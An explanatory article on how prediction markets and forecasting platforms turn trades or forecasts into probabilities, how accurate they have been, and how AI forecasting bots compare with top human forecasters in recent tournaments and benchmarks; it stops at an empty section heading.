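# AI traders and AI forecasters in prediction markets and on forecasting platforms

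## How do prediction markets and forecasting platforms produce a probability?

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. On a forecasting platform, people or programs submit probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. The questions range from interest-rate decisions and Senate races to measles cases and the next day's high temperature. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two leading prediction markets, use real money, while Manifold, also a prediction market, uses play money. Metaculus is a forecasting platform. Programs take part on all four under much the same rules as people.

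### The one-dollar contract

Prediction markets trade event contracts. A "Yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract pays the reverse. The exchange takes no position of its own, so the traders fund the payout. If one trader puts up 40 cents for Yes and another puts up 60 cents for No, the winner collects the combined dollar. A Yes price of 40 cents is usually read as a 40 percent chance, as in Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026).

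The case for reading the price as a probability rests on traders' self-interest. If a trader believes the chance is 55 percent, the contract is worth 55 cents to her on average, so buying at 40 cents brings an expected gain of 15 cents. Her purchases push the price up, while someone who believes the chance is 30 percent sells and pushes it down. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how other traders see the price move, infer that the buyer may know something, revise their own estimates and trade again, until the price combines information that was scattered among them. Economists call this information aggregation, and it is imperfect even among people. Galanis cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

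The prices of several contracts on the same quantity can also be combined into a probability distribution. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, treats the price of each Kalshi weather contract as the probability that the day's high falls in that contract's range. The ranges run from "81°F or lower" through two-degree steps to "90°F or higher". Inflation contracts use thresholds instead. If "above 2.5 percent" trades at 60 cents and "above 2.6 percent" at 45, the prices imply a 15 percent chance of a figure in between.

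Fees are the simplest reason a price can differ from a probability. If each trade costs one cent per contract, a trader who believes an event has a 70 percent chance of happening will buy only below 69 cents and sell only above 71, so the price can stay anywhere between the two without her trading.

Locked-up money affects prices more. Unless the venue pays interest, a stake earns nothing until the question resolves, so if savings accounts pay 4 percent, a contract certain to pay a dollar in a year is worth about 96 cents today. The distortion is worst for unlikely events. If a contract trades at 3 cents when the true chance is 1 percent, betting against it ties up 97 cents for an expected gain of 2 cents. The same money would earn almost 4 cents in a savings account over a year, so traders have no reason to correct the price.

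Traders' attitudes to risk also affect prices. Someone who would lose her job in a recession may pay 30 cents for a recession contract she thinks is only 25 percent likely to pay out, because it works as insurance. For this reason, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, use the term "risk-neutral" for the probabilities that would justify the prices if traders cared only about the average payoff.

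Even when traders ignore risk, the market price may not equal their average belief. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) summarizes a result by the economist Charles Manski, who showed that the price does not determine that average. Suppose traders have equal budgets and each stakes everything. At a price of 0.70, a dollar buys 1/0.70 Yes contracts or 1/0.30 No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market balances only when 70 percent of the money is on Yes. The price therefore shows only that 70 percent of the traders put the chance above 0.70 and 30 percent put it below. Their average belief could be as low as 0.49, if the Yes buyers put the chance just above 0.70 and the No buyers put it at zero, or as high as 0.91, if the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers put the chance just under 0.70. The range narrows as traders'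 beliefs become more similar.

The oldest known of these gaps is the favorite–longshot bias, the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to return less than bets on likely ones. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned slightly under one cent. The 19-cent loss is uncertain, since its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. It also shrank to about 6 cents when every contract was given equal weight, and became a gain of 4 cents when related contracts were grouped by event. Sports markets showed no such pattern. Losses were no smaller in events where sellers can share collateral across outcomes, which suggests that the money sellers must lock up does not fully explain the bias.

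*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches. Prices were close to how often those outcomes occurred in the middle of a contract's life, but much less accurate near expiry. Parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, cost more than the prices of the individual bets implied, and the markup grew with the number of bets.

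### Order books and automatic market makers

Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers. The trader whose offer waits in the book is the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker. Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is at 68 cents, and sellers offer 200 contracts at 71 cents and another 1,000 at 73. A taker who wants 600 contracts buys 200 at 71 and 400 at 73 and pays $434, and the last traded price becomes 73 cents. The quoted probability is often the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which this trade raises from 69.5 to 70.5 percent.

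A market's liquidity is how much one can trade without moving the price far. Market makers supply it by quoting prices at which they will buy and sell. They earn the gap between the two prices but risk losing money to better-informed traders. Diercks and colleagues name the trading firm Susquehanna as one of Kalshi's market makers, and automated accounts do much of this quoting. When nobody is quoting prices, the last trade may be days old and the displayed number means little.

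A formula can do the job instead. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automatic market maker that will always quote a price. It keeps count of the Yes shares and No shares it has sold, *y* and *n*, and computes a cost function:

C(y, n) = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of Yes at any moment is e^(y/b) divided by (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). This price is always between 0 and 1, and the Yes and No prices add up to 1. The constant *b* sets the liquidity.

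With *b* = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50 and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.31. To raise the price to 0.70, a trader must buy 100 × ln(0.70/0.30) = 84.73 shares. This raises C to 120.40, so she pays $51.08, or about 60 cents a share. If the event happens, she collects $84.73, for a profit of $33.65; if not, she loses the $51.08. A trader who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance stops buying when the price reaches 0.70, because the next share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. With *b* = 1,000, the same price change would cost ten times as much.

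A sponsor has to cover the market maker's losses. If the market starts at even odds, the market maker can lose at most *b* × ln 2, about $69 in the example, and that loss is what the sponsor pays for the information. The subsidy seems to help most when there are few traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that the scoring-rule market produced more accurate forecasts than the order book, especially on questions with little activity.

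### Forecasts without trading

Forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of trading, and they can revise them while the question is open. For a quantity such as a price or a count of cases, they submit a distribution over the possible values. The site then publishes the community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median of all forecasters that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five people answer 55, 60, 62, 70 and 95 percent, the plain median is 62 percent and the mean is above 68, because the one extreme answer has little effect on the median. In a market, the person who gave that answer could have moved the price as far as their money allowed.

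Prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus differ mainly in how they weight opinions. A market weights each opinion by the money behind it, so a confident trader with a large stake has more influence, whether or not she is right. The median used on Metaculus gives each forecaster about the same influence, and forecasters have a reason to report what they believe because they are scored on accuracy.

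The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

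Metaculus uses a logarithmic score with the same property. Its head-to-head score compares two forecasters, or two teams, on one question:

100 × ln(A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

If A gives an event a probability of 0.8, B gives it 0.7 and the event happens, A gets 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or 13.4 points. If it does not happen, A gets 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or −40.5 points. A score of zero means that A and B did equally well, and an average of −20 means that A typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 82 percent as high as B's. The related peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. Metaculus reports that by this measure its community prediction, which combines the crowd's forecasts, has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

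The two designs also share a logarithmic formula. The trader in the example above, who moved the price from 0.50 to 0.70, won $33.65 if she was right. Metaculus would award the same number of points, 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), to a forecaster who said 0.7 against a rival who said 0.5. A scoring-rule market pays each trader for how much she improved on the previous trader's price.

### From wording to resolution

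A question in a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament asked for the US national average price of regular gasoline in April 2026, in dollars per gallon. Each detail prevents a dispute about which price counts, since premium costs more than regular, prices differ between states, and a weekly figure would not match a monthly one. The question also needs a resolution source, the record that decides the outcome, which here was the US Energy Information Administration's website.

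A question then opens, collects forecasts and closes, on a schedule that depends on the contest. Metaculus ran a tournament in 2025 for forecasting bots, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that research questions and submit probabilities. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it two hours later. Its Pro forecasters, whom the site selects for their strong records and pays, had two days for each of their questions, and the site hid their answers so that bots couldn't copy them. After a question closes, it resolves when its source publishes the result. The gasoline question resolved at $4.103, and forecasters who had put more probability near that figure scored better.

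A prediction market would split the same question into contracts with different thresholds. If the figure came out between $4.00 and $4.25, the "above $4.00" contract would pay a dollar and the "above $4.25" contract would pay nothing. Trading could continue until shortly before the figure was released.

Some questions don't resolve cleanly. Metaculus annulled four of the 100 questions it put to its Pro forecasters in that 2025 tournament. On a market, the person, vote or program that reports the outcome is called the oracle. Its report decides who gets paid, even if the report is disputed or doesn't match what happened. Prices therefore reflect how traders expect the oracle to apply the question's wording, as well as how likely they think the event is.

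### The venues and what people trade there

Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, by Pew Research Center's count. Polymarket's international exchange accounted for $9 billion of the April figure, which leaves about $15 billion for Kalshi. Polymarket's separate US exchange, which had recently come under federal regulation as Kalshi already had, added $1.3 billion. Pew compares these figures with the $14 billion a month that Americans bet through legal sportsbooks in 2025, but the comparison overstates the markets' relative size because Pew counts every contract at its one-dollar face value, even if the buyer paid five cents.

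The mix of subjects also depends on how trading is measured. The first two columns below show Pew's shares of volume from July 2024 to April 2026. The other two come from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who counted purchases and dollars actually paid on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026.

| Subject | Kalshi, volume | Polymarket, volume | Polymarket, purchases | Polymarket, dollars paid |
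|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% | 9.3% | 28.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% | 67.2% | 25.2% |
| Technology | under 9% | under 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Two thirds of Polymarket purchases concern cryptocurrency, and most of these trades are small. The technology category, which probably includes most questions about AI, drew $260 million over more than three years. That is an average of about $60,000 for each of its roughly 4,300 contracts, compared with about $225,000 for a political contract.

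Manifold and Metaculus have no dollar volume to compare. Manifold users can write their own questions, so the questions cover a wide range of topics and are unevenly worded. Metaculus questions tend to be about geopolitics, economics, science and technology. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, one of the platform's most-cited questions is when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

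### Why people use the numbers as a check, and how accurate they have been

A trader whose prediction fails loses money, and a Metaculus forecaster's score stays on a public record, whereas a pundit or a company can make a bold prediction and forget it later. Anyone can also look up the probability while the claim is still news. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that when hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, a Polymarket contract put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year at 19 percent, which later fell to 5 percent. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 such risk-monitoring markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $3.8 billion in volume. Diercks and colleagues suggest that central bankers use Kalshi prices to check whether the public has understood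 them.

A probability from a market or forecasting platform can serve as an independent check on another source only if it is accurate and its errors are neither shared with nor derived from that source. If traders simply copied a company's own forecast, the price would appear to confirm the forecast but add no information.

The largest test of accuracy, by Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, comes from Tel Aviv University. It first circulated as *The knowability of the future* and was published in PNAS in 2026. The researchers checked whether 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus were calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent probability happened about 70 percent of the time. The forecasts covered ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years, and overall they were calibrated. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые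 попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life.

The exceptions were military conflict, international relations and technology, where the platforms overestimated the chances of events, and elections, where they underestimated them. The public probability of a coming technical breakthrough is therefore probably somewhat too high. An average over all subjects hides these differences, as *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also argues in its comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, horizon and trade size.

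"Can't beat that," wrote the economist Alex Tabarrok of the overall result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that one can beat it easily. In a league where every match has a winner, giving each team 50 percent is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score catches the difference, because it splits into parts. Sort the forecasts into groups *k*, each with *n_k* of the *N* forecasts, a stated probability *p_k* and an actual frequency *o_k*, and let *ō* be the frequency over all questions. Then:

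Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the calibration error. The second rewards a forecaster for separating events that happen from events that do not, and the third reflects how hard the questions were. In the 2025 Metaculus tournament, 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a program that answered 20 percent every time would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.16 without using any information about individual questions. Decker is right that calibration alone is an easy standard to meet. The PNAS data show somewhat more than calibration, since forecasts got better at separating events that happened from events that did not as the date approached. A million contracts also provide fewer than a million independent observations, because contracts on the same event rise and fall together, and a single Polymarket event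 can have as many as 144.

Prediction markets forecast economic data about as well as professional forecasters and other financial markets, and sometimes better. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with both on US data since 2022. About 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's average error on the interest rate was very close to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's survey. On the day before the meeting, Kalshi's most likely outcome had been right every time, a significant improvement on interest-rate futures. Kalshi also beat the Bloomberg consensus on headline inflation and roughly tied it on core inflation and unemployment. The perfect record is less impressive given that the Fed meets only eight times a year and usually signals its decisions. Kalshi's larger advantage may be that its distribution updates all day, while the survey comes out every six weeks.

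The clearest case of a market beating other forecasts is weather. Crosier found that, after one hour of trading, Kalshi's forecast of the next day's high had an error about 10 percent smaller than that of the best public forecast across seven American cities. The market was more accurate in six of the seven. Between updates, the official forecast then moved four times as far toward the market's forecast as the market moved toward the official one, which is hard to explain if traders were merely copying the official number.

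Prediction markets have done less well on elections. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that for most of the 2026 midterm race, the markets were no more accurate than forecasts based on polls. They did better only near Election Day, as the polls became outdated. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races from the day before the vote. The company's Superforecasters, people it certifies for a top record, had a better Brier score than Polymarket, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, and 16 races is a small sample. It takes about 90 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70 percent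 of the time from one who is right 60 percent.

Decker found no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate. He then looked at Polymarket traders who had just won a bet by luck and put the winnings into other markets. In the short run, this extra money changed neither the prices nor their accuracy.

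## How accurate are AI forecasters compared with people?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months from public information. In mid-2025 they were clearly worse. The evidence comes from Metaculus's tournaments between bots and Pro forecasters, the Metaculus Cup, which both people and bots enter, and ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The typical bot is still much less accurate than the best ones, and AI has not yet clearly beaten a team of experts in any contest.

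### How a forecasting bot works

One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for an initial public offering before March 15. A bot starts by reading the question's wording, including the deadline, the resolution source, and fine print such as whether a confidential draft would count. Mistakes at this stage can greatly lower a bot's score. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, describes a highly ranked bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. Other bots mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain answers.

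The bot then searches for news, since a language model's knowledge ends with its training data. In a live test of AIA Forecaster, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. The system also did better when it could use its first results to decide what to look up next than when it searched only once. The choice of search service seems to matter little. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. The best two averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

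A bot next considers the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For the OpenAI question, it might look at how many companies that were reportedly preparing an offering filed within ten weeks. According to Metaculus, the bot that won the second-quarter tournament in 2025 wrote one report on comparable past cases and another on the details of the current case, then made five predictions. Metaculus's own bots use a simpler prompt of about 30 lines. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice in a tournament where 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved No.

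A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so most bots forecast several times and combine the results. Metaculus's bots forecast five times. Some developers also mix models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Combining forecasts from several bots seems to help too. In spring 2026 the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

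Some bots then recalibrate the combined forecast. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two constants, *a* and *c*, to the bot's past forecasts and their outcomes:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + c

Here *p* is the original probability and *p′* the corrected one. If a bot has been overconfident, *a* is below 1. With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, a forecast of 95 percent becomes 91 percent and a forecast of 60 percent becomes 58 percent. Metaculus applied this correction to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments and improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gains are small but statistically significant.

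A bot may cap its forecasts, for example at 95 percent, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident errors. Forecasting 99 percent instead of 95 percent gains 100 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 4 points, if the event happens and loses about 161 points if it doesn't. The higher forecast improves the bot's expected score only if the bot is right more than 97.5 percent of the time, and misreading one article can cancel the gains from about forty correct forecasts.

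Much of the advice about these steps comes from surveys of bot makers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* had 39 respondents in fall 2025. Metaculus ran another survey in spring 2026 and compared the answers with the scores of up to 42 bots. The table shows how strongly each practice correlated with a bot's score, where 0 means no relationship. The fall figures for base rates and capping cover only prize winners.

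| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Spending more hours on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The apparent benefits of base rates and capping disappeared within a season. The spring survey tested 33 features, so chance alone would make one or two appear statistically significant. Four appeared significant, but none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. The survey covered so few bots that it could have missed practices that help a little.

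Controlled comparisons provide better evidence. Metaculus runs dozens of bots that share a prompt but use different models. In eight pairs, both bots used the same model, but one did a standard amount of reasoning and the other did more. The bot that did more reasoning scored higher in every pair. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 4.6 points per question with standard reasoning and 11.3 with more. If the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this result would happen about once in 256 tries. However, the pairs aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

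Until mid-2025, a bot needed little more than a good model to place near the top of Metaculus's tournaments. Metaculus's own one-prompt bot won the first-quarter 2025 tournament using OpenAI's o1 and came second in the next one using o3. By spring 2026, Metaculus's best bot placed 18th of 173. Most developers had adopted leading models by then, so bots' results began to depend more on the software around the model, often called the harness or scaffolding. In fall 2025, the top five bots beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Building such software doesn't require a large company, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

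### Bot teams against Pro forecasters

Several early claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from tests on questions that had already resolved. Such tests are quick, but the answer can leak in through a misdated search result or the model's training data. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Metaculus's synthesis cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier score when models were told to act as if they didn't know the outcome.

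The comparison can also be uneven. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a system by Phan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The researchers had recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's. Before recalibration, the system's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid leaks by asking only about future events. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the 111 bots from outside developers were eligible for $50,000 in prizes. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, chosen at random, and had three days for each. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see those forecasts or the discussion.

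Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on questions the Pros had not answered and taking the top ten. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky on the questions used for the comparison. Metaculus then computed the head-to-head score from each team's median forecast, or from its average distribution for numeric questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for all six seasons in which bots were compared with Pros. The third column converts each score into the probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the Pros gave it.

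| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability relative to Pros' | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | about −7 to 6 |

The first four scores show no clear trend, because their intervals overlap so much that the true gap could have been 15 points throughout. But the change from Q2 2025 to spring 2026 was almost 19 points, about four times its standard error, so it was probably not due to luck.

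Better bots are the most likely cause, but the questions also changed. If more of the spring questions had obvious answers, both teams would have given similar probabilities, and the gap would have shrunk even with the same bots. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, with nearly the same number of questions, so the teams' scores differed much less from question to question. Either better bots or easier questions would produce that pattern. Metaculus would need to enter some of the 2025 bots, with their old models, in a 2026 tournament to separate the two effects.

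The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because it is less precise. Its gap of 0.26 points and p-value of 0.935 imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the wide interval in the table. The p-value means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time, not that the teams are 94 percent likely to be equal. Weighting the two 2026 seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. This interval excludes a gap as large as those of 2025 but allows a small advantage for either side.

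Results also varied between questions. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The bot team scored 3.47 on numeric questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, though there were only nine multiple-choice questions. Part of the bots' lead on numeric questions may not reflect skill. If a quantity can only be a whole number, a bot can submit a distribution with a spike at every whole number, while a person has to draw a curve on the screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

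Individual Pros have lost ground to the bots more slowly than the Pro team's narrow lead might suggest. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros held six of the top ten places. These rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, because a few of the hundreds of bots will do well by chance.

Most bots are much worse than the top ten. The team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about the same as the top-ten team in late 2024. In spring, performance started to decline once the team grew past ten bots and leveled off at around fifty bots. Taking the median cannot help when most of a team's members are weak or make the same mistake.

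These results come from questions that resolve within months, mostly from public sources, and on which the bots forecast once without updating. According to Metaculus's synthesis, nobody had compared bots with people on a company's internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time, where the relevant facts are in private documents.

Pros may use language models for their research, so the tournaments compare AI working alone with experts who can use AI. They do not measure how either would do against experts without it. In an experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made participants' forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate.

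### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for people. Each season lasts about four months and has around fifty questions, on subjects such as elections in Nepal or an American attack on Iran. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes, according to Metaculus (2026).

AI entries have climbed steadily in the Cup's rankings. A bot from the startup Mantic came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that fall. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen, another forecasting company, came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, during the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places, and the bot laertes led with 661 points to the top person's 621, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished first and second when the Cup ended in September. No AI had won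 it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

The bot finished ahead of every person who entered, but this win does not show that it would do so regularly. Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions, and as more bots enter, one of them is more likely to come first even if none has improved. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such rankings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

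Percentile rankings in the Cup are even less informative. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, in the top 7 percent, but it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Points accumulate, so most of the people it beat ranked lower because they had answered fewer questions. In spring 2026 another Metaculus bot came 33rd both among all 1,130 entrants and among the 54 who answered most of the questions. The companies' bots at the top of the table have also beaten the regular participants, which is a much stronger result than beating 99 percent of everyone who signed up.

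### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems with Superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates from public records, including economic statistics, stock prices, Wikipedia and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The dataset questions suit AI because most require looking up a long data series and working out how often it rises or falls, while market questions more often concern one-off events.

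In October 2025, the Superforecasters were more accurate than GPT-4.5 on the benchmark, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better). The institute found that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 points a year. At that rate, the models would match the Superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity with superforecasters in July 2026, four months ahead of that central estimate. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, runs several models and has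 another model review their reasoning.

The statement rests on a test of whether each system was as accurate as the Superforecasters overall. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, none low enough to reject equal accuracy. As with Metaculus's summer result, a high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the data are too noisy to tell them apart. The lower p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind make a real human lead more plausible than it is for Cassi. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

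AI systems rank higher on the preliminary leaderboard, where 17 submissions placed above the Superforecasters. The top three came from the company Torchcast. This leaderboard uses only dataset questions and gives results about ten days after a system enters. Its rankings can still change, and they exclude the questions on which people are thought to have the advantage.

Good Judgment objected within weeks. The company sells its Superforecasters' predictions, so it would lose business if customers decided a bot was just as good. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024. Since then the AI systems have answered new questions and the Superforecasters have answered none, so the institute has to estimate statistically how well the humans would have done on them. The institute lists this among its caveats and agrees that the estimate becomes less reliable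 over time.

The 2024 forecasts may also understate what Superforecasters can do, because the participants worked largely alone and rarely updated. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment cites earlier randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The benchmark therefore compares 2026 AI systems with individual Superforecasters working under 2024 conditions, and does not show how those systems would do against a Superforecaster team today.

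Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions are whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Anyone could answer these largely from sports and climate data, so they resemble dataset questions. Some AI systems are also given a market price for market questions and may copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found no forecaster that reliably beat the price it was given.

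The rest of Good Judgment's evidence is weaker. Good Judgment reports that language models have not equaled Superforecasters in its client work, but says that the sample is small. It also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the Superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90. The Superforecasters were right, but the test covers only about a dozen meetings, and most were easy to predict by the day of the decision.

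Good Judgment also relies on Metaculus's statement that Pros had led bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly tournament. That statement covers the four tournaments up to mid-2025 and no longer holds after the two 2026 results, which were both close to zero. The 2026 results also partly address the complaint about old human forecasts, because Metaculus's Pros work on the same questions as the bots in the same week and can talk to one another. Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters, but in both comparisons the human lead has become too small to detect.

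The institute planned a new Superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. New forecasts would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, but the objection about teams would remain if the Superforecasters again worked alone. Good Judgment has proposed a different contest, with continuous updating, a public dashboard and questions chosen by people with real decisions to make.

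### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that it would not meaningfully outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, so even an AI that reached that limit would be only slightly more accurate.

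By December 2026 no result had contradicted them. The best bot team was still marginally behind the Pro team, and ForecastBench pointed to parity at most. In the summer Cup, AI beat individual people on a mixture of topics. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, but equalling them would not amount to meaningfully outperforming them.

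The results do not confirm the prediction either, because bots should catch up with people whether or not people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The difference should appear only afterward, when bots either stop improving or pull ahead. In a synthesis written before the 2026 team results, Metaculus extended the trend in its model rankings and estimated that even simple one-prompt bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. Bots with better software should pass them sooner. If the scores of these better bots instead stay near zero for several seasons while the underlying models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will be much more plausible.

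If scores varied as much from question to question as they did in spring 2026, distinguishing a bot lead as small as two points from chance would take more than 300 shared questions, about three times as many as Metaculus used that season. Collecting that many geopolitical questions would take even longer, because they make up only part of each tournament.

The prediction also doesn't specify what counts as a meaningful lead or a simple tool. A two-point lead on Metaculus's scale means giving the actual outcome a probability about 2 percent higher in relative terms, such as 51 percent instead of 50. Few people would notice that difference when making a decision. If a language model counts as a simple tool, the human teams in the comparison will improve whenever the models do.

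## How much of the trading is automated, and who supplies the liquidity?

On Polymarket, software places most of the trades but accounts for less than half of the money. Its share is highest in the last minutes before a market settles and lowest on questions more than a week from an answer, where people are most likely to want a forecast. Kalshi does not publish the account data needed for a similar count. Both venues rely on market makers for liquidity, who have little reason to keep quoting prices when news breaks.

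### Three kinds of automated account

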